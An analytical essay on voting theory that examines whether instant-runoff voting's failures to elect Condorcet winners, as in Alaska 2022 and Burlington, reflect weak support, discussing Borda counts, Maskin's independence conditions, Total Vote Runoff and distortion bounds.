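McCune and Wilson identify two more cases besides Burlington and Alaska, both from 2021: a mayoral election in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a city council election in Moab, Utah. They describe both as a "center squeeze", in which candidates on either side leave a centrist Condorcet winner with too few first choices to avoid elimination.

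Larger samples confirm that few elections lack a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić found that two of 538 American elections lacked one, as did 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian elections. The two American exceptions were a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis and the 2022 race for a seat on Oakland's school board. In Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

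### Can the IRV winner be the weak one?

IRV never elects the candidate with the fewest first choices. Nor, ties aside, does it elect a Condorcet loser, who loses to every rival. McCune and Wilson asked how often it elects the weakest of three candidates under four other definitions:

- The Borda loser has the fewest points when each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last.
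- The Bucklin loser has the fewest first and second choices combined. (If someone has a majority of first choices, only those count.)
- Another candidate may have the most last places.
- The candidate with the lowest social utility has the greatest total distance from the voters on a map of political positions.

A winner can be weak in several of these ways at once. In their example with 19 voters, six rank the candidates A, B, C; eight rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them C, B, A. IRV eliminates C, who has five first choices, and elects A over B by 10 to 9. Yet A has the fewest Borda points (16, against 23 for B and 18 for C), the fewest first and second choices combined, and the most last-place rankings.

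If preferences are single-peaked and every voter ranks all three candidates, IRV cannot elect the Bucklin loser or the candidate with the most last places. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so a majority ranks one of the outer candidates last. That candidate loses to both rivals, so IRV cannot elect them. In the Left–Centre–Right example, Right has 51 last places and Left has 49, and IRV elects Left.

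McCune and Wilson then analyzed ballots from real elections. Most of these elections had more than three candidates, so they ran the IRV count until three remained. They filled in the missing rankings proportionally, and the table shows how often the IRV winner was then the weakest candidate.

| Elections | Borda loser | Bucklin loser | Most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (401) | 1 (0.25%) | 9 (2.24%) | 11 (2.74%) |
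| Australia (325) | 1 (0.31%) | 11 (3.38%) | 19 (5.85%) |
| Scotland (1,128) | 17 (1.51%) | 62 (5.50%) | 101 (8.95%) |

The Scottish figures are harder to interpret because most of those elections filled several seats and parties often ran more than one candidate. When McCune and Wilson kept only one candidate per party, the number of winners with the most last places fell from 101 to 38.

The results also depend on how one treats incomplete ballots. Without the filled-in rankings, the IRV winner was the Bucklin loser in only two of the 401 American elections, Moab and Minneapolis. In Minneapolis, three ways of giving Borda points to unranked candidates produced three different losers from the same ballots. Robin Worlobah, the IRV winner, came last if a bullet vote gave the other two candidates nothing. Cam Gordon came last if it gave them half a point each, and Yusra Arab if it gave them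 one point each.

McCune and Wilson could not test the social-utility definition on these elections, because a ranked ballot does not show how far a voter is from each candidate. They instead simulated elections with 4,001 voters and three candidates on a line or a plane, assuming that a voter's utility falls by one unit for each unit of distance from a candidate. With complete ballots and most voters near the middle of a line, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest utility in 0.19 per cent of simulations. In a two-dimensional electorate with strong divisions on both issues, the figure was 2.7 per cent. It rose to 21.2 per cent when each voter also had a 35 per cent chance of ranking only one candidate.

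Condorcet rules generally did slightly better than IRV by this measure, with a larger advantage in highly polarised electorates. With incomplete ballots, the two performed about equally. McCune and Wilson also note that a Condorcet winner can have the lowest social utility of any candidate. All these comparisons depend on the assumed link between distance and utility.

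## Do few first choices show weak support?

When IRV eliminates a Condorcet winner, its defenders often answer that the candidate lacked real support. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The candidate is the first choice of few voters.
2. A first choice marks strong support, and a lower rank marks mild support.
3. Strong support should count for more than mild support.
4. So the candidate should not win merely by beating every rival head to head.

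Slatky, writing for FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, comes close to all four steps. He grants that most voters prefer the Condorcet winner to each rival, but says this may only mean that the candidate is "disliked less". He imagines a liberal and a conservative with 40 to 50 per cent of the vote each, and a moderate with 10 to 15 per cent. The moderate is the second choice of the other two candidates' supporters and beats each rival head to head, but Slatky argues that being "hated the least" doesn't make a candidate "liked the most". He takes Andy Montroll's 22 per cent of first choices in Burlington as a sign that Montroll failed to make his case to enough people.

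Other supporters of IRV say similar things. Hill (2022), in *Alaska Election Results Show Why Condorcet Is Obsolete*, objects to commentators who judge every electoral system by whether it elects the Condorcet winner. Sightline, a think tank in the Pacific Northwest, writes in *Don't Let this 'Voting Theorist' Curb Your Electoral Reform Momentum* (2017) that "Condorcet does not necessarily mean most support". Mathematicians sometimes use the same language without arguing for IRV. Haensch, in *The Story Your Ballot Doesn't Tell*, a May 2026 column for the American Mathematical Society, writes that Nick Begich had broad support in Alaska but lacked "that intensity of first-choice preference".

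### How much a first choice shows

First choices mark stronger support in the sense that each voter likes her first choice better than her second. But the argument compares one candidate's first choices with another candidate's second choices, and these come largely from different people. The argument also works only if voters like their first choices much more than their second. A voter who ranks Left first may like Centre almost as much, as Ann does in the earlier example. A voter may also be lukewarm about her first choice, because she has to put someone first however poor the field is.

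In Haensch's own model, a voter who ranks the centre candidate second can like her more than another voter likes the left candidate he ranks first, if liking falls with distance at the same rate for everyone. The model places voters on a line from −2 (Democrat) to 2 (Republican), with a left candidate at −1.8, a centre candidate at 0.4 and a right candidate at 1.6, and voters rank the candidates by distance. A voter at 1.05 ranks the right candidate first, at a distance of 0.55, and the centre candidate second, at 0.65. A voter at −0.75 ranks the left candidate first, at a distance of 1.05.

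Slatky's contrast between "liked" and "disliked less" requires a zero point, which rankings also leave out. The zero could be how a voter feels about a candidate she neither likes nor dislikes. Suppose one voter rates Left, Centre and Right at 3, 2 and −1, and another rates them at −1, −2 and −5. Both have the same ranking and the same gaps, so their preferences are equally intense if they share a unit. But the first voter likes Left, while the second dislikes all three candidates and ranks Left first because she dislikes Left least. Slatky's suspicion about the Condorcet winner's second-choice support therefore applies to any candidate's first-choice support too.

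### A similar rival

How many first choices a candidate gets also depends on who else is running. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer Green to Brown and the other 40 prefer Brown. A new candidate, Olive, then enters with nearly the same policies as Green. The table gives each voter's utilities on a common scale.

| Voters | Green | Olive | Brown | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0 | Green, Olive, Brown |
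| 31 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | Olive, Green, Brown |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.90 | Brown, Green, Olive |

Green has 60 first choices before Olive enters and 29 afterwards, though every voter likes Green as much as before. Green's total utility is 66 in both cases, the highest of the three candidates. Green beats Brown by 60 to 40 and Olive by 69 to 31, but IRV eliminates Green first and elects Olive. If five rivals like Olive entered and the 60 voters split equally among the six similar candidates, Green would have ten first choices, as few as Centre has in the earlier example.

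Under IRV, Brown doesn't win just because Green and Olive divide the majority, which Sightline counts among IRV's strengths. This property is called independence of clones, where clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. Adding a clone of one candidate cannot change the winner from one of the clones to a non-clone. But IRV achieves this by transferring votes from Green to Olive, not by treating Brown's 40 first choices as a sign that Brown has the most support.

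An IRV advocate could reply that Centre's situation is different, because Centre lies between two distinct rivals and isn't a copy of either. That may be true, but we can't confirm it from the ballots. When there are three candidates, a voter's second choice is ranked next to both of the others. In the example with 45 Left voters and 45 Right voters, Centre is ranked next to Left on 96 of the 100 ballots and next to Right on 94. These rankings are compatible with Centre being nearly identical to Left, nearly identical to Right, or far from both.

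### Does IRV favour strong support?

Suppose that second choices really are worth less than first choices. It still matters how much less. In Alaska, give a candidate one point for each first choice, w points for each second choice and nothing otherwise. Begich then has 53,810 + 81,456w points and Mary Peltola has 75,799 + 19,119w. Begich overtakes her once w is above about 0.35, and Sarah Palin is never ahead of Peltola. So one could hold that a second choice is worth only 40 per cent of a first choice and still conclude that Begich had the most support. (In the 100-voter example, the same scoring puts Centre ahead once w is above about 0.42. The earlier threshold of 0.39 was slightly lower because it gave Left nothing for its six second choices.)

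IRV gives some second choices full weight and others none, depending on the order in which it eliminates candidates, so it doesn't apply this kind of discount. In Burlington, Kurt Wright led Bob Kiss when three candidates remained. Kiss overtook him in the last round by gaining 1,332 votes from people who preferred Montroll to either of them. Someone who thinks lower choices mark mild support should be uneasy about this result, because Kiss needed those votes to win. Slatky instead presents the view of IRV's supporters, who see Kiss's comeback as a good example of the method at work.

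Sightline defends these transfers by arguing that every voter has one vote in each round, which is an appeal to equality. In the last round, the vote of someone who barely prefers Kiss to Wright counts as much as the vote of someone who has campaigned for Kiss all year.

The argument from first choices would fit plurality voting better. Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, so lower choices never count. Based on the three-way totals, plurality rule would have elected Wright, who would have lost a head-to-head race against either Kiss or Montroll.

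### What beating every rival shows

Slatky is right that voters may have little enthusiasm for a Condorcet winner. Centre still beats both rivals even if the 90 voters who rank it second value it only a tenth as much as their first choice. Some supporters of Condorcet rules accept that the rules ignore intensity. Foley and Maskin, for example, write that the Borda count takes account of intensity, "unlike Condorcet".

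The statistician Andrew Gelman made a related objection in July 2026, when he published Rosenman's analysis of the Maine primary on his blog. Gelman asked why he should care who would win a head-to-head race, and added that "intensity of preference could matter too". He also pointed out that head-to-head comparisons become practical only after a long list of possible candidates has been narrowed to a few. He would rather rate candidates by adding up pluses and minuses for their attributes. This objection applies to IRV as much as to a Condorcet rule, because IRV doesn't record pluses and minuses either.

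Slatky has a further argument, which does concern strength. He asks whether the 80 to 90 per cent of voters who lean clearly to one side would prefer their own candidate to have some chance of winning. If each such voter assigns a utility of 1 to her own side's candidate, 0 to the other side's and m to the moderate, she prefers an even coin toss between the two sides to the moderate only if m is below 0.5. If the odds are uneven, m must be lower still for voters on the weaker side to prefer the gamble. At 70 to 30, for example, it must be below 0.3. The answer to Slatky's question is therefore yes only if these voters place the moderate nearer to the candidate they like least, and their rankings don't show whether they do.

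He also claims that Condorcet winners are centrist whatever the electorate wants. But when preferences are single-peaked, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite, so it depends on the electorate. If most voters want a left-wing candidate, the median voter is one of them, and that candidate wins under a Condorcet rule. The moderate wins in Slatky's example because neither wing has a majority.

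### The core support criterion

Hyman and colleagues defend IRV without relying on how strongly voters feel. They precisely define the distinction between core support and broad support, which they credit to Hill. A candidate's broad support against a rival comes from everyone who ranks the candidate above the rival, so this is the support a Condorcet rule counts. They use their core support criterion to describe IRV as a set of head-to-head contests too, but with some ballots left out.

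The procedure begins with the complete IRV order, which in Alaska was Peltola, Palin, Begich. Take two candidates from this order.

1. Ignore every candidate who finished below both of them. Hyman and colleagues call these candidates minor, relative to the lower of the two.
2. Every other candidate is major. Leave out the ballots of voters who prefer some other major candidate to both members of the pair.
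3. Count the remaining ballots. The order meets the criterion if the higher-placed candidate wins every such contest.

| Contest | Ballots left out | Result with core support | Result with all ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola and Begich | 58,973 with Palin first | Peltola 75,799, Begich 53,810 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |
| Palin and Begich | 75,799 with Peltola first | Palin 58,973, Begich 53,810 | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 |
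| Peltola and Palin | None | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |

Begich finished last, so no candidate is minor relative to him, and first choices decide his two contests. He is a minor candidate in the contest between Peltola and Palin, so his voters' second choices count there.

The definition works, although it looks circular, because only the IRV order passes, apart from ties. The final order determines which ballots count, and those ballots have to reproduce the order. The head-to-head order, for example, is Begich, Peltola, Palin. Since Palin is last, the contest between Begich and Palin leaves out only the ballots with Peltola first. Begich loses that contest by 53,810 to 58,973, so the order fails because it places him above Palin. In general, the last candidate in a passing order must have fewer first choices than each of the others, and the same must be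 true again after that candidate is removed, which is how IRV eliminates candidates.

Hyman and colleagues justify leaving those ballots out by appealing to freedom of association, which they take to include a freedom not to associate. Members of a political party may choose a nominee without letting outsiders vote, and so may a party's caucus in parliament. In Alaska, they argue, IRV let Republicans choose between Begich and Palin without interference from Democrats, and let opponents of Donald Trump choose a candidate without interference from his supporters. IRV did, however, let Begich's voters choose between Peltola and Palin. Hyman and colleagues think this appropriate because those voters seemed readier to support someone else. About 79 per cent of them ranked a second candidate, compared with 69 per cent of Peltola's voters and 64 per cent of Palin's.

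None of this concerns how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. A Palin voter might think Begich nearly as good as Palin and Peltola a disaster. The criterion leaves her out of the contest between Begich and Peltola, along with Palin voters who hardly care which of those two wins. Yet a Begich voter who only slightly prefers Peltola to Palin gets a full vote in the contest between Peltola and Palin. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that arguments from freedom of association need more information about an electorate than ranked ballots contain. Anyone using their defence has to look at parties and political context as well as the number of first choices.

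The defence has weaknesses as applied to Alaska. A party primary chooses a party's candidate, and other voters get their say in the general election. This was the general election, and its winner would represent everyone, including Palin's supporters. Trump's opponents are also not an organisation with members. Nearly two thirds of Palin's voters ranked a second candidate, 15 percentage points fewer than Begich's voters, but only Begich's voters had their second choices counted.

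The treatment of Palin's voters also depended on her lead of 5,163 first choices over Begich. If she had finished just behind him, she would have been the minor candidate, and her voters would have helped to choose between Begich and Peltola. Hyman and colleagues accept that supporters can lose influence when their candidate gains enough votes to become a major one. They regard this as unavoidable if a society wants to give a say to supporters of minor candidates but not to supporters of other major ones. Their position is consistent, but it makes a voter's right to take part depend on whether her favourite finishes just ahead of another candidate or just behind.

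### Maskin's argument from irrelevant alternatives

Foley and Maskin use Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) to reach the opposite conclusion. Under IIA, society's order of two candidates depends only on how voters order those two. Foley and Maskin start with the Red, Purple and Blue election described earlier, in which Purple is the Condorcet winner with 25 per cent of first choices and IRV elects Red. They then change one group's ballots so that everyone ranks Blue last.

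| Election | 45% of voters | 25% of voters | 30% of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Red, Purple, Blue | Purple, Red, Blue | Blue, Purple, Red |
| Changed | Red, Purple, Blue | Purple, Red, Blue | Purple, Red, Blue |

Purple's first choices rise from 25 to 55 per cent, though no voter has changed how they rank Purple against Red. Foley and Maskin think it obvious that Purple should win the changed election, where she has a majority of first choices. Since the rankings of Purple and Red are the same in both elections, IIA implies that Red should not win the original one. Red has more first choices than Blue (45 per cent to 30) and more second choices (25 per cent to none), so Blue shouldn't win the original election either, which leaves Purple as the winner.

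Someone who cares about intensity need not accept the argument's starting point. If the 45 per cent who prefer Red to Purple care far more about the choice than the 55 per cent who prefer Purple, as in Dahl's intensity problem, Red has the higher total utility in both elections. IIA combined with majority rule doesn't account for this possibility, so the argument doesn't prove that Purple has the stronger support.

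IRV is hard to defend by appealing to strength of preference, because its choice between Red and Purple can depend on whether Blue runs. IRV elects Red if Blue stays on the ballot, but if Blue withdraws, the 30 per cent who supported Blue vote for Purple, who then beats Red by 55 to 45. Yet voters' preferences between Red and Purple are equally strong in both cases, unless Blue's presence changes how they feel about the other two. Whichever of the two has the higher total utility therefore has it in both cases, so strength of preference can't justify electing Red in one and Purple in the other.

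Freedom of association could justify the switch. Hyman and colleagues reject IIA on these grounds, arguing that Palin was "far from irrelevant" to the choice between Peltola and Begich. In their view, her supporters belonged to a different camp and had no claim to a say in that choice unless she stopped being a major candidate, for example by withdrawing. Whether to elect Purple therefore depends on whether Blue's supporters should have a vote between Purple and Red while Blue is still a serious contender.

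Head-to-head counts can satisfy IIA only when a Condorcet winner exists, and Foley and Maskin restrict their claim to such elections.

### Alaska under approval and STAR voting

Other kinds of ballots might have revealed more about support for Begich. In *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, the mathematician Jeanne Clelland used the cast vote record to estimate what would have happened under approval voting and STAR voting. Under approval voting, each voter votes for as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under STAR ("Score Then Automatic Runoff") voting, voters give each candidate zero to five stars. The two candidates with the most stars go into a runoff, and each ballot counts for whichever of the two has more stars on it.

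For approval voting, Clelland assumed that the 56,309 people who ranked only one candidate would approve only that one. She assumed that the other 132,273 would approve their first choice and not their last, and she varied the number who would also approve their second choice from none to all.

| Candidate | Fewest approvals | Most approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | 53,810 | 135,266 |
| Peltola | 75,799 | 94,918 |
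| Palin | 58,973 | 90,671 |

The same ballots are thus compatible with either 29 or 72 per cent of voters approving Begich. Even Palin could in principle have won, if Begich's voters had approved her, her voters had not approved him, and nobody had approved a candidate from the other party.

To narrow the range, Clelland assumed that voters would approve their second choice at the same rate whoever their first and second choices were, which she calls unrealistic. Under that assumption, Begich would overtake Peltola at about 1.36 approvals per ballot. She compared this with six three-candidate races in St. Louis's 2021 primaries, which used approval voting, where voters approved an average of 1.1 or 1.2 candidates. She concluded that Peltola would probably still have won.

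That comparison makes Begich's position look worse than it was. Based on the ballot counts, he would need about 35 per cent of the voters who ranked all three candidates to approve their second choice, giving those voters an average of about 1.35 approvals. But people who ranked only one candidate would approve only one, so the average over all ballots would be about 1.25. The St. Louis averages should be compared with this figure, which is much closer to 1.2 than 1.36 is. At an average of exactly 1.2, Peltola would beat Begich by roughly 81,000 to 77,000 under the same assumptions. Clelland's forecast may still be right, but it depends on a small difference and on whether voters in a partisan statewide election would behave like voters in nonpartisan city primaries.

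For STAR voting, Clelland assumed that voters would give their first choice five stars and their last choice none, and that those who ranked all three candidates would give their second choice between one and four. Begich's total then lies between 350,506 and 594,874, Peltola's between 398,114 and 455,471, and Palin's between 326,563 and 421,657. Begich would need only to finish in the top two, since he would beat either rival in the runoff. If the voters who ranked him second gave him an average of 1.88 stars, he would pass Palin's highest possible total. Clelland concluded that he would almost certainly have won.

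Begich's likely victory under STAR voting doesn't show that voters liked him strongly. An average of two stars out of five from those who ranked him second would have been enough, because the runoff counts only which finalist each voter gave more stars. Clelland's estimates show that Begich's 53,810 first choices set a minimum for his support but don't determine its size. Depending on how voters felt about their second choices, he could have been the most widely approved candidate by a large margin or the least approved of the three.

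The same candidates ran again in November 2022, along with a Libertarian whom IRV eliminated first. With three candidates left, Begich had 24.5 per cent of the vote, only four points less than in August. But this time Peltola was the Condorcet winner and beat him head to head with 55.4 per cent. The share of her voters who ranked nobody else rose from 31 to 51 per cent. They may have liked Begich less, or seen no need for a second choice now that Peltola had already won once. Begich's first-choice share alone would have been weak evidence that he had gone from beating her to losing clearly.

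Voters can also use approvals and scores tactically, so these don't purely measure how much voters like each candidate. Sightline makes this point about Burlington. If voters had approved every candidate they ranked, Montroll would have led with 6,589 approvals, ahead of Kiss with 5,694 and Wright with 5,380. But approving Montroll could have made a Wright or Kiss supporter's own favourite lose, and Sightline expects both campaigns would have told their voters not to. If all voters had approved only their favourite of the three, Wright would have won with 2,945 approvals to Kiss's 2,585 and Montroll's 2,045.

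Sightline ran a similar calculation for scores from one to nine. If voters had given their first through fifth choices 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, Montroll would have won with 41,020 points to 37,515 for Kiss and 37,504 for Wright. With 9, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points instead, Wright would have won.

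## Borda points and the welfare that rankings can guarantee

Sightline's two scoring scales gave Burlington different winners because one of them put a bigger gap between a first choice and a second. The Borda count makes every gap the same by giving a candidate one point for each candidate ranked lower on a ballot. With three candidates, a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet.

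In the example with 100 voters, Centre gets 110 points, 20 from its ten first choices and 90 from its 90 second choices. Left gets 96 and Right 94. Halving these gives 55, 48 and 47, which would be the candidates' total utilities if every voter valued her first choice at 1, her second at 0.5 and her last at 0. The Borda count treats everyone as if m were 0.5, so Centre gets 110 points whether the voters who rank it second like it nearly as much as their favourite or hardly at all.

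One can also interpret the points without mentioning strength. A candidate gets one point for each rival it beats on a ballot, so its Borda total is the sum of its votes in all its head-to-head contests. Centre's 110 is 55 votes against Left plus 55 against Right, and Left's 96 is 45 against Centre plus 51 against Right. This interpretation doesn't require equally spaced ranks, but it treats a high total as only a count of votes.

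### An option ranked between two others

Suppose 60 voters rank the candidates A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Most voters put A first, but B wins the Borda count with 140 points to A's 120 and C's 40. The 60 voters each place A one rank above B, and the 40 voters each place B two ranks above A, so B gains 80 points on A and loses only 60. If C drops out, A and B are one rank apart on every ballot and A wins by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

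C's position on those 40 ballots may be evidence of a strong preference for B over A or an accident of who was running, depending on what C is like. The table gives two sets of utilities that fit the ballots, assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake.

| | 60 voters | 40 voters | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C differs from both A and B | A 1, B 0.5, C 0 | B 1, C 0.5, A 0 | 60 | 70 |
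| C is a slightly worse copy of B | A 1, B 0.01, C 0 | B 1, C 0.99, A 0 | 60 | 40.6 |

If C differs from both, the Borda count elects the candidate with the higher total. If C is a copy of B, the 40 voters rank it between B and A only because it resembles B, and the 60 care about the choice between A and B almost as much as the 40 do. The Borda count then elects the candidate with the lower total. B's party could even have nominated C to help B win, whereas under plurality rule a similar candidate would take votes from B.

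### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Arrow's independence condition, IIA, forbids any use of C's position when society compares A with B. Maskin thinks this is too strict. In *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020), he proposed a weaker condition that lets election results reflect preference intensity. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) develops the idea. If each voter ranks x and y in the same order in both of two elections, with the same number of options between them, the weaker condition requires society to order x and y the same way in both. If that number changes, society's order may change too.

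His reason for counting the options in between is statistical. Suppose an observer knows how a voter ranks x, y and z but nothing else that distinguishes them. The voter's utilities are 10, 6 and 0, and the observer thinks each way of assigning them to the options is equally likely. If z lies between x and y, the gap between x and y is 10. If z is at the bottom, the gap is 4, and if z is at the top, it is 6. The gap is largest with z in between whichever three numbers we choose, so the expected gap is also largest then, even if the observer doesn't know the numbers.

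Borda points imply that the expected gap is twice as large, but the argument shows only that it is larger. Maskin says that the observer can infer nothing more about the gaps without knowing how utilities are distributed. If utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected utilities of a voter's three options are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so equal spacing is right on average. If most utilities are low and a few are very high, the gap at the top tends to be bigger. With an exponential distribution, for instance, the expected gap between first and second is twice the gap between second and third, which corresponds to 3 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. Left would then win the 100-voter example with 141 points, and Centre would have 120.

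The right spacing is therefore partly an empirical question. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier and colleagues derive the rules that maximise expected total utility when the distribution favours no option in advance. They also show how to compute such rules from samples when the distribution is more complicated.

Maskin's main result singles out the Borda count. He proves that it is the only rule that ranks the options for every possible set of ballots and satisfies his weaker condition together with five others:

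- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- If voters move x up relative to y, x doesn't fall relative to y in society's ranking, and a tie between them breaks in x's favour.
- If several separate groups of voters would each produce the same ranking without ties, the option at the top also wins when the groups vote together.
- Society's ranking doesn't jump at isolated points (a condition called continuity).

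The ratio of two to one comes from a step in the proof. Suppose a third of voters rank x, y, z, another third y, z, x and the rest z, x, y. If society put x above y, then by relabelling the options it must also put y above z and z above x, which is impossible for a ranking. So x and y must tie. Two thirds of the voters place x one rank above y, and one third place y two ranks above x. Two voters with a gap of one rank therefore balance one voter with a gap of two. In the A, B, C example, A has only 60 per cent of voters and would need two thirds to tie with B, so any rule that meets the conditions must place B above A.

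The exact ratio comes from symmetry, not from evidence about how strongly anyone feels. Maskin points out that the Borda count compares different people's preferences in a particular way, although no such comparison appears in his conditions. The theorem needs all of its conditions. He cites a rule by Gendler for three options that meets every condition except the one about separate groups. Gendler (2024) studies such alternatives in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*.

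As Maskin argues, his assumption that the observer is ignorant is easiest to defend when society chooses a voting rule long before it knows which options will come up. The assumption is less convincing once parties know the rule and can nominate copies of their own candidates, because an observer could often recognise the copies.

IRV fails even the weaker condition. In Foley and Maskin's two elections with Red, Purple and Blue, no voter ranks Blue between Red and Purple, yet IRV puts Red ahead in one and Purple ahead in the other. The condition allows some kinds of evidence of intensity from rankings, but the change in Blue's position is not one of them.

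### Total Vote Runoff

Maskin notes that someone may want to count preference intensity in welfare economics, where the options are policies, but not in political elections. For elections, he and Foley favour Condorcet winners, which the Borda count doesn't always choose. In a November 2022 Washington Post article, they proposed a method that uses Borda points but always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. *Total Vote Runoff* (Foley 2023) gives the details.

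Like IRV, Total Vote Runoff first elects any candidate with a majority of first choices. If nobody has one, it eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda total (Foley's "total votes") and recalculates the totals for those who remain. This continues until someone has a majority. In the 100-voter example, it eliminates Right, with 94 points, and Centre beats Left by 55 to 45. In the example with groups of 60 and 40 voters, it elects A immediately.

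A Condorcet winner can never have the lowest Borda total. Each head-to-head contest divides its votes between two candidates, so candidates get half the votes on average. A Condorcet winner gets more than half in every contest, which puts its total above the average, and the lowest total can't be above the average. (If a ballot ranks neither candidate in a contest, Foley gives each of them half a vote, so the argument still works.)

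Foley illustrates the method with an imaginary Senate race in Ohio between J.D. Vance, Rob Portman and Tim Ryan. Ryan is the first choice of 40 per cent of voters and Vance of 35 per cent, and all of them put Portman second. The remaining 25 per cent put Portman first, made up of 18 per cent who put Vance second and 7 per cent who put Ryan second.

IRV eliminates Portman, and Vance then beats Ryan 53 to 47. The Borda totals are 125 for Portman, 88 for Vance and 87 for Ryan, so Total Vote Runoff eliminates Ryan, even though he has the most first choices. Portman then beats Vance 65 to 35.

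On the Alaska ballot counts given earlier, with half votes for unranked candidates, Nick Begich would have had about 211,600 Borda points, Mary Peltola 187,000 and Sarah Palin 167,200. Total Vote Runoff would have eliminated Palin and elected Begich.

None of this makes Total Vote Runoff sensitive to intensity, because the Borda points affect only the order of elimination, and a Condorcet winner survives any order.

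Foley argues that the method resists tactical voting, but he focuses on one tactic, in which an extreme candidate's supporters rank nobody else. In one of his examples, 39 per cent of voters put a Trump-aligned Republican first, 21 per cent a traditional Republican and 40 per cent a Democrat. The traditional Republican would win if everyone ranked all three sincerely. If the 39 per cent rank only their favourite, the Democrat wins, which is worse for them than a win for the traditional Republican.

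They could do better by ranking the Democrat second and the traditional Republican last. Total Vote Runoff would then eliminate the traditional Republican, who would have 82 points, against 99 for the Trump-aligned candidate they favour and 119 for the Democrat. The Trump-aligned candidate would then beat the Democrat by 60 to 40, with the 21 per cent's second preferences. IRV would elect the same candidate on sincere ballots. Borda points give voters a reason to exaggerate the distance between two candidates by ranking others between them, which makes rank positions less reliable as evidence of intensity.

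### The worst case without a common space

Suppose we want a high total utility but have only rankings. Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed a way to measure how badly a voting rule can do, called distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, survey the research that followed. For a given set of ballots and utilities consistent with them, compute

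(highest total utility of any candidate) ÷ (total utility of the elected candidate).

The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can approach over all ballots and all utilities consistent with them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always elects a candidate with the highest total.

A rule that uses only rankings can choose badly even in a tie between two candidates. Suppose half the voters prefer X, half prefer Y, and the rule elects X. If X's supporters value both candidates at 0.5, while Y's supporters value Y at 1 and X at 0, Y's total value is three times X's. Electing Y would carry the same risk, because the two groups' values could be reversed.

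With more candidates, a Condorcet winner can be much worse. In an election with 100 voters, 49 rank Left, Centre, Right, another 49 rank Right, Centre, Left, and two put Centre first. Centre beats each rival by 51 to 49. Each voter gives their first choice a utility of 1 and their last choice 0, and the 98 voters who rank Centre second give it m. Centre's total utility is then 2 + 98m, and Left's is about 49. If m is near 0, Left's total is more than 24 times Centre's, whereas if m is near 1, electing Left gives up only about half of the available utility.

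This asymmetry is a point in favour of IRV. With three candidates and complete ballots, an IRV winner must have at least a quarter of the first choices, because it needs half the votes in the last round and any transfers it received came from a candidate with no more first choices than it had. Its total utility is therefore at least a quarter of the maximum possible. A Condorcet winner has no such minimum, since it may have almost no first choices. However, the IRV winner's minimum can halve with each extra candidate, falling to a sixteenth with five candidates.

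Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1 instead of running from 0 to 1. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that the Borda count's distortion is then unlimited. For example, if three rivals each have a third of the first choices and every voter ranks X second, X easily wins the Borda count and is also the Condorcet winner, but every voter might value X at nearly 0.

Plurality rule is safer, because no candidate's total utility can be more than k² times the winner's, where k is the number of candidates. With n voters, the plurality winner has at least n/k first choices. Each voter's k utilities add up to 1, so her favourite is worth at least 1/k to her. The winner's total is therefore at least n/k², and no candidate's total can exceed n.

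Caragiannis and others proved that no rule can do much better without using chance. Anshelevich and colleagues explain this with an example in which k − 2 candidates split the first choices equally and the other two are each ranked second on half the ballots. If a rule elects one of those two, everyone who ranks it second might value it at 0. If it elects one of the k − 2 candidates, that candidate's few supporters might be indifferent among all k candidates, while one of the two second choices has a total value of about n/4.

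Choosing partly at random lowers the worst-case distortion, because distortion then compares the best candidate with the average result. Boutilier and colleagues proposed a rule that starts with a coin toss. On heads, it picks any candidate with equal probability. On tails, it picks a candidate with probability proportional to a score of 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on. Its distortion grows roughly like √k times a logarithmic factor. Kahng, Latifian and Shah, in *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, report that newer rules remove that factor and that √k is the best possible rate of growth.

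### When voters rank candidates by distance

The guarantees improve if voters' preferences have more structure. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, assume that voters and candidates are points in a space, such as a map of political positions, and that voters rank nearer candidates higher. The aim is to elect the candidate with the smallest total distance to the voters. The voting rule uses only the rankings, not the positions. But the model assumes that a given distance matters equally to every voter, which provides the common unit that rankings lack.

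Under these assumptions, a Condorcet winner's total distance from the voters is at most three times the lowest total of any candidate. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, which says that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Let W be the Condorcet winner, O the candidate with the lowest total distance from the voters, and D the distance between W and O. Assume all n voters rank both candidates.

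1. More than half the voters prefer W to O. For each of them, W costs no more than O.
2. For each of the others, fewer than n/2, W costs at most D more than O, because one could travel to O and then on to W.
3. Adding these up, cost(W) ≤ cost(O) + nD/2.
4. For a voter who prefers W, D is at most her distance to O plus her distance to W, and so at most twice her distance to O. Her distance to O is therefore at least D/2.
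5. More than n/2 voters are at least that far from O, so cost(O) ≥ nD/4, which means that nD/2 ≤ 2 × cost(O).
6. Substituting this into step 3 gives cost(W) ≤ 3 × cost(O).

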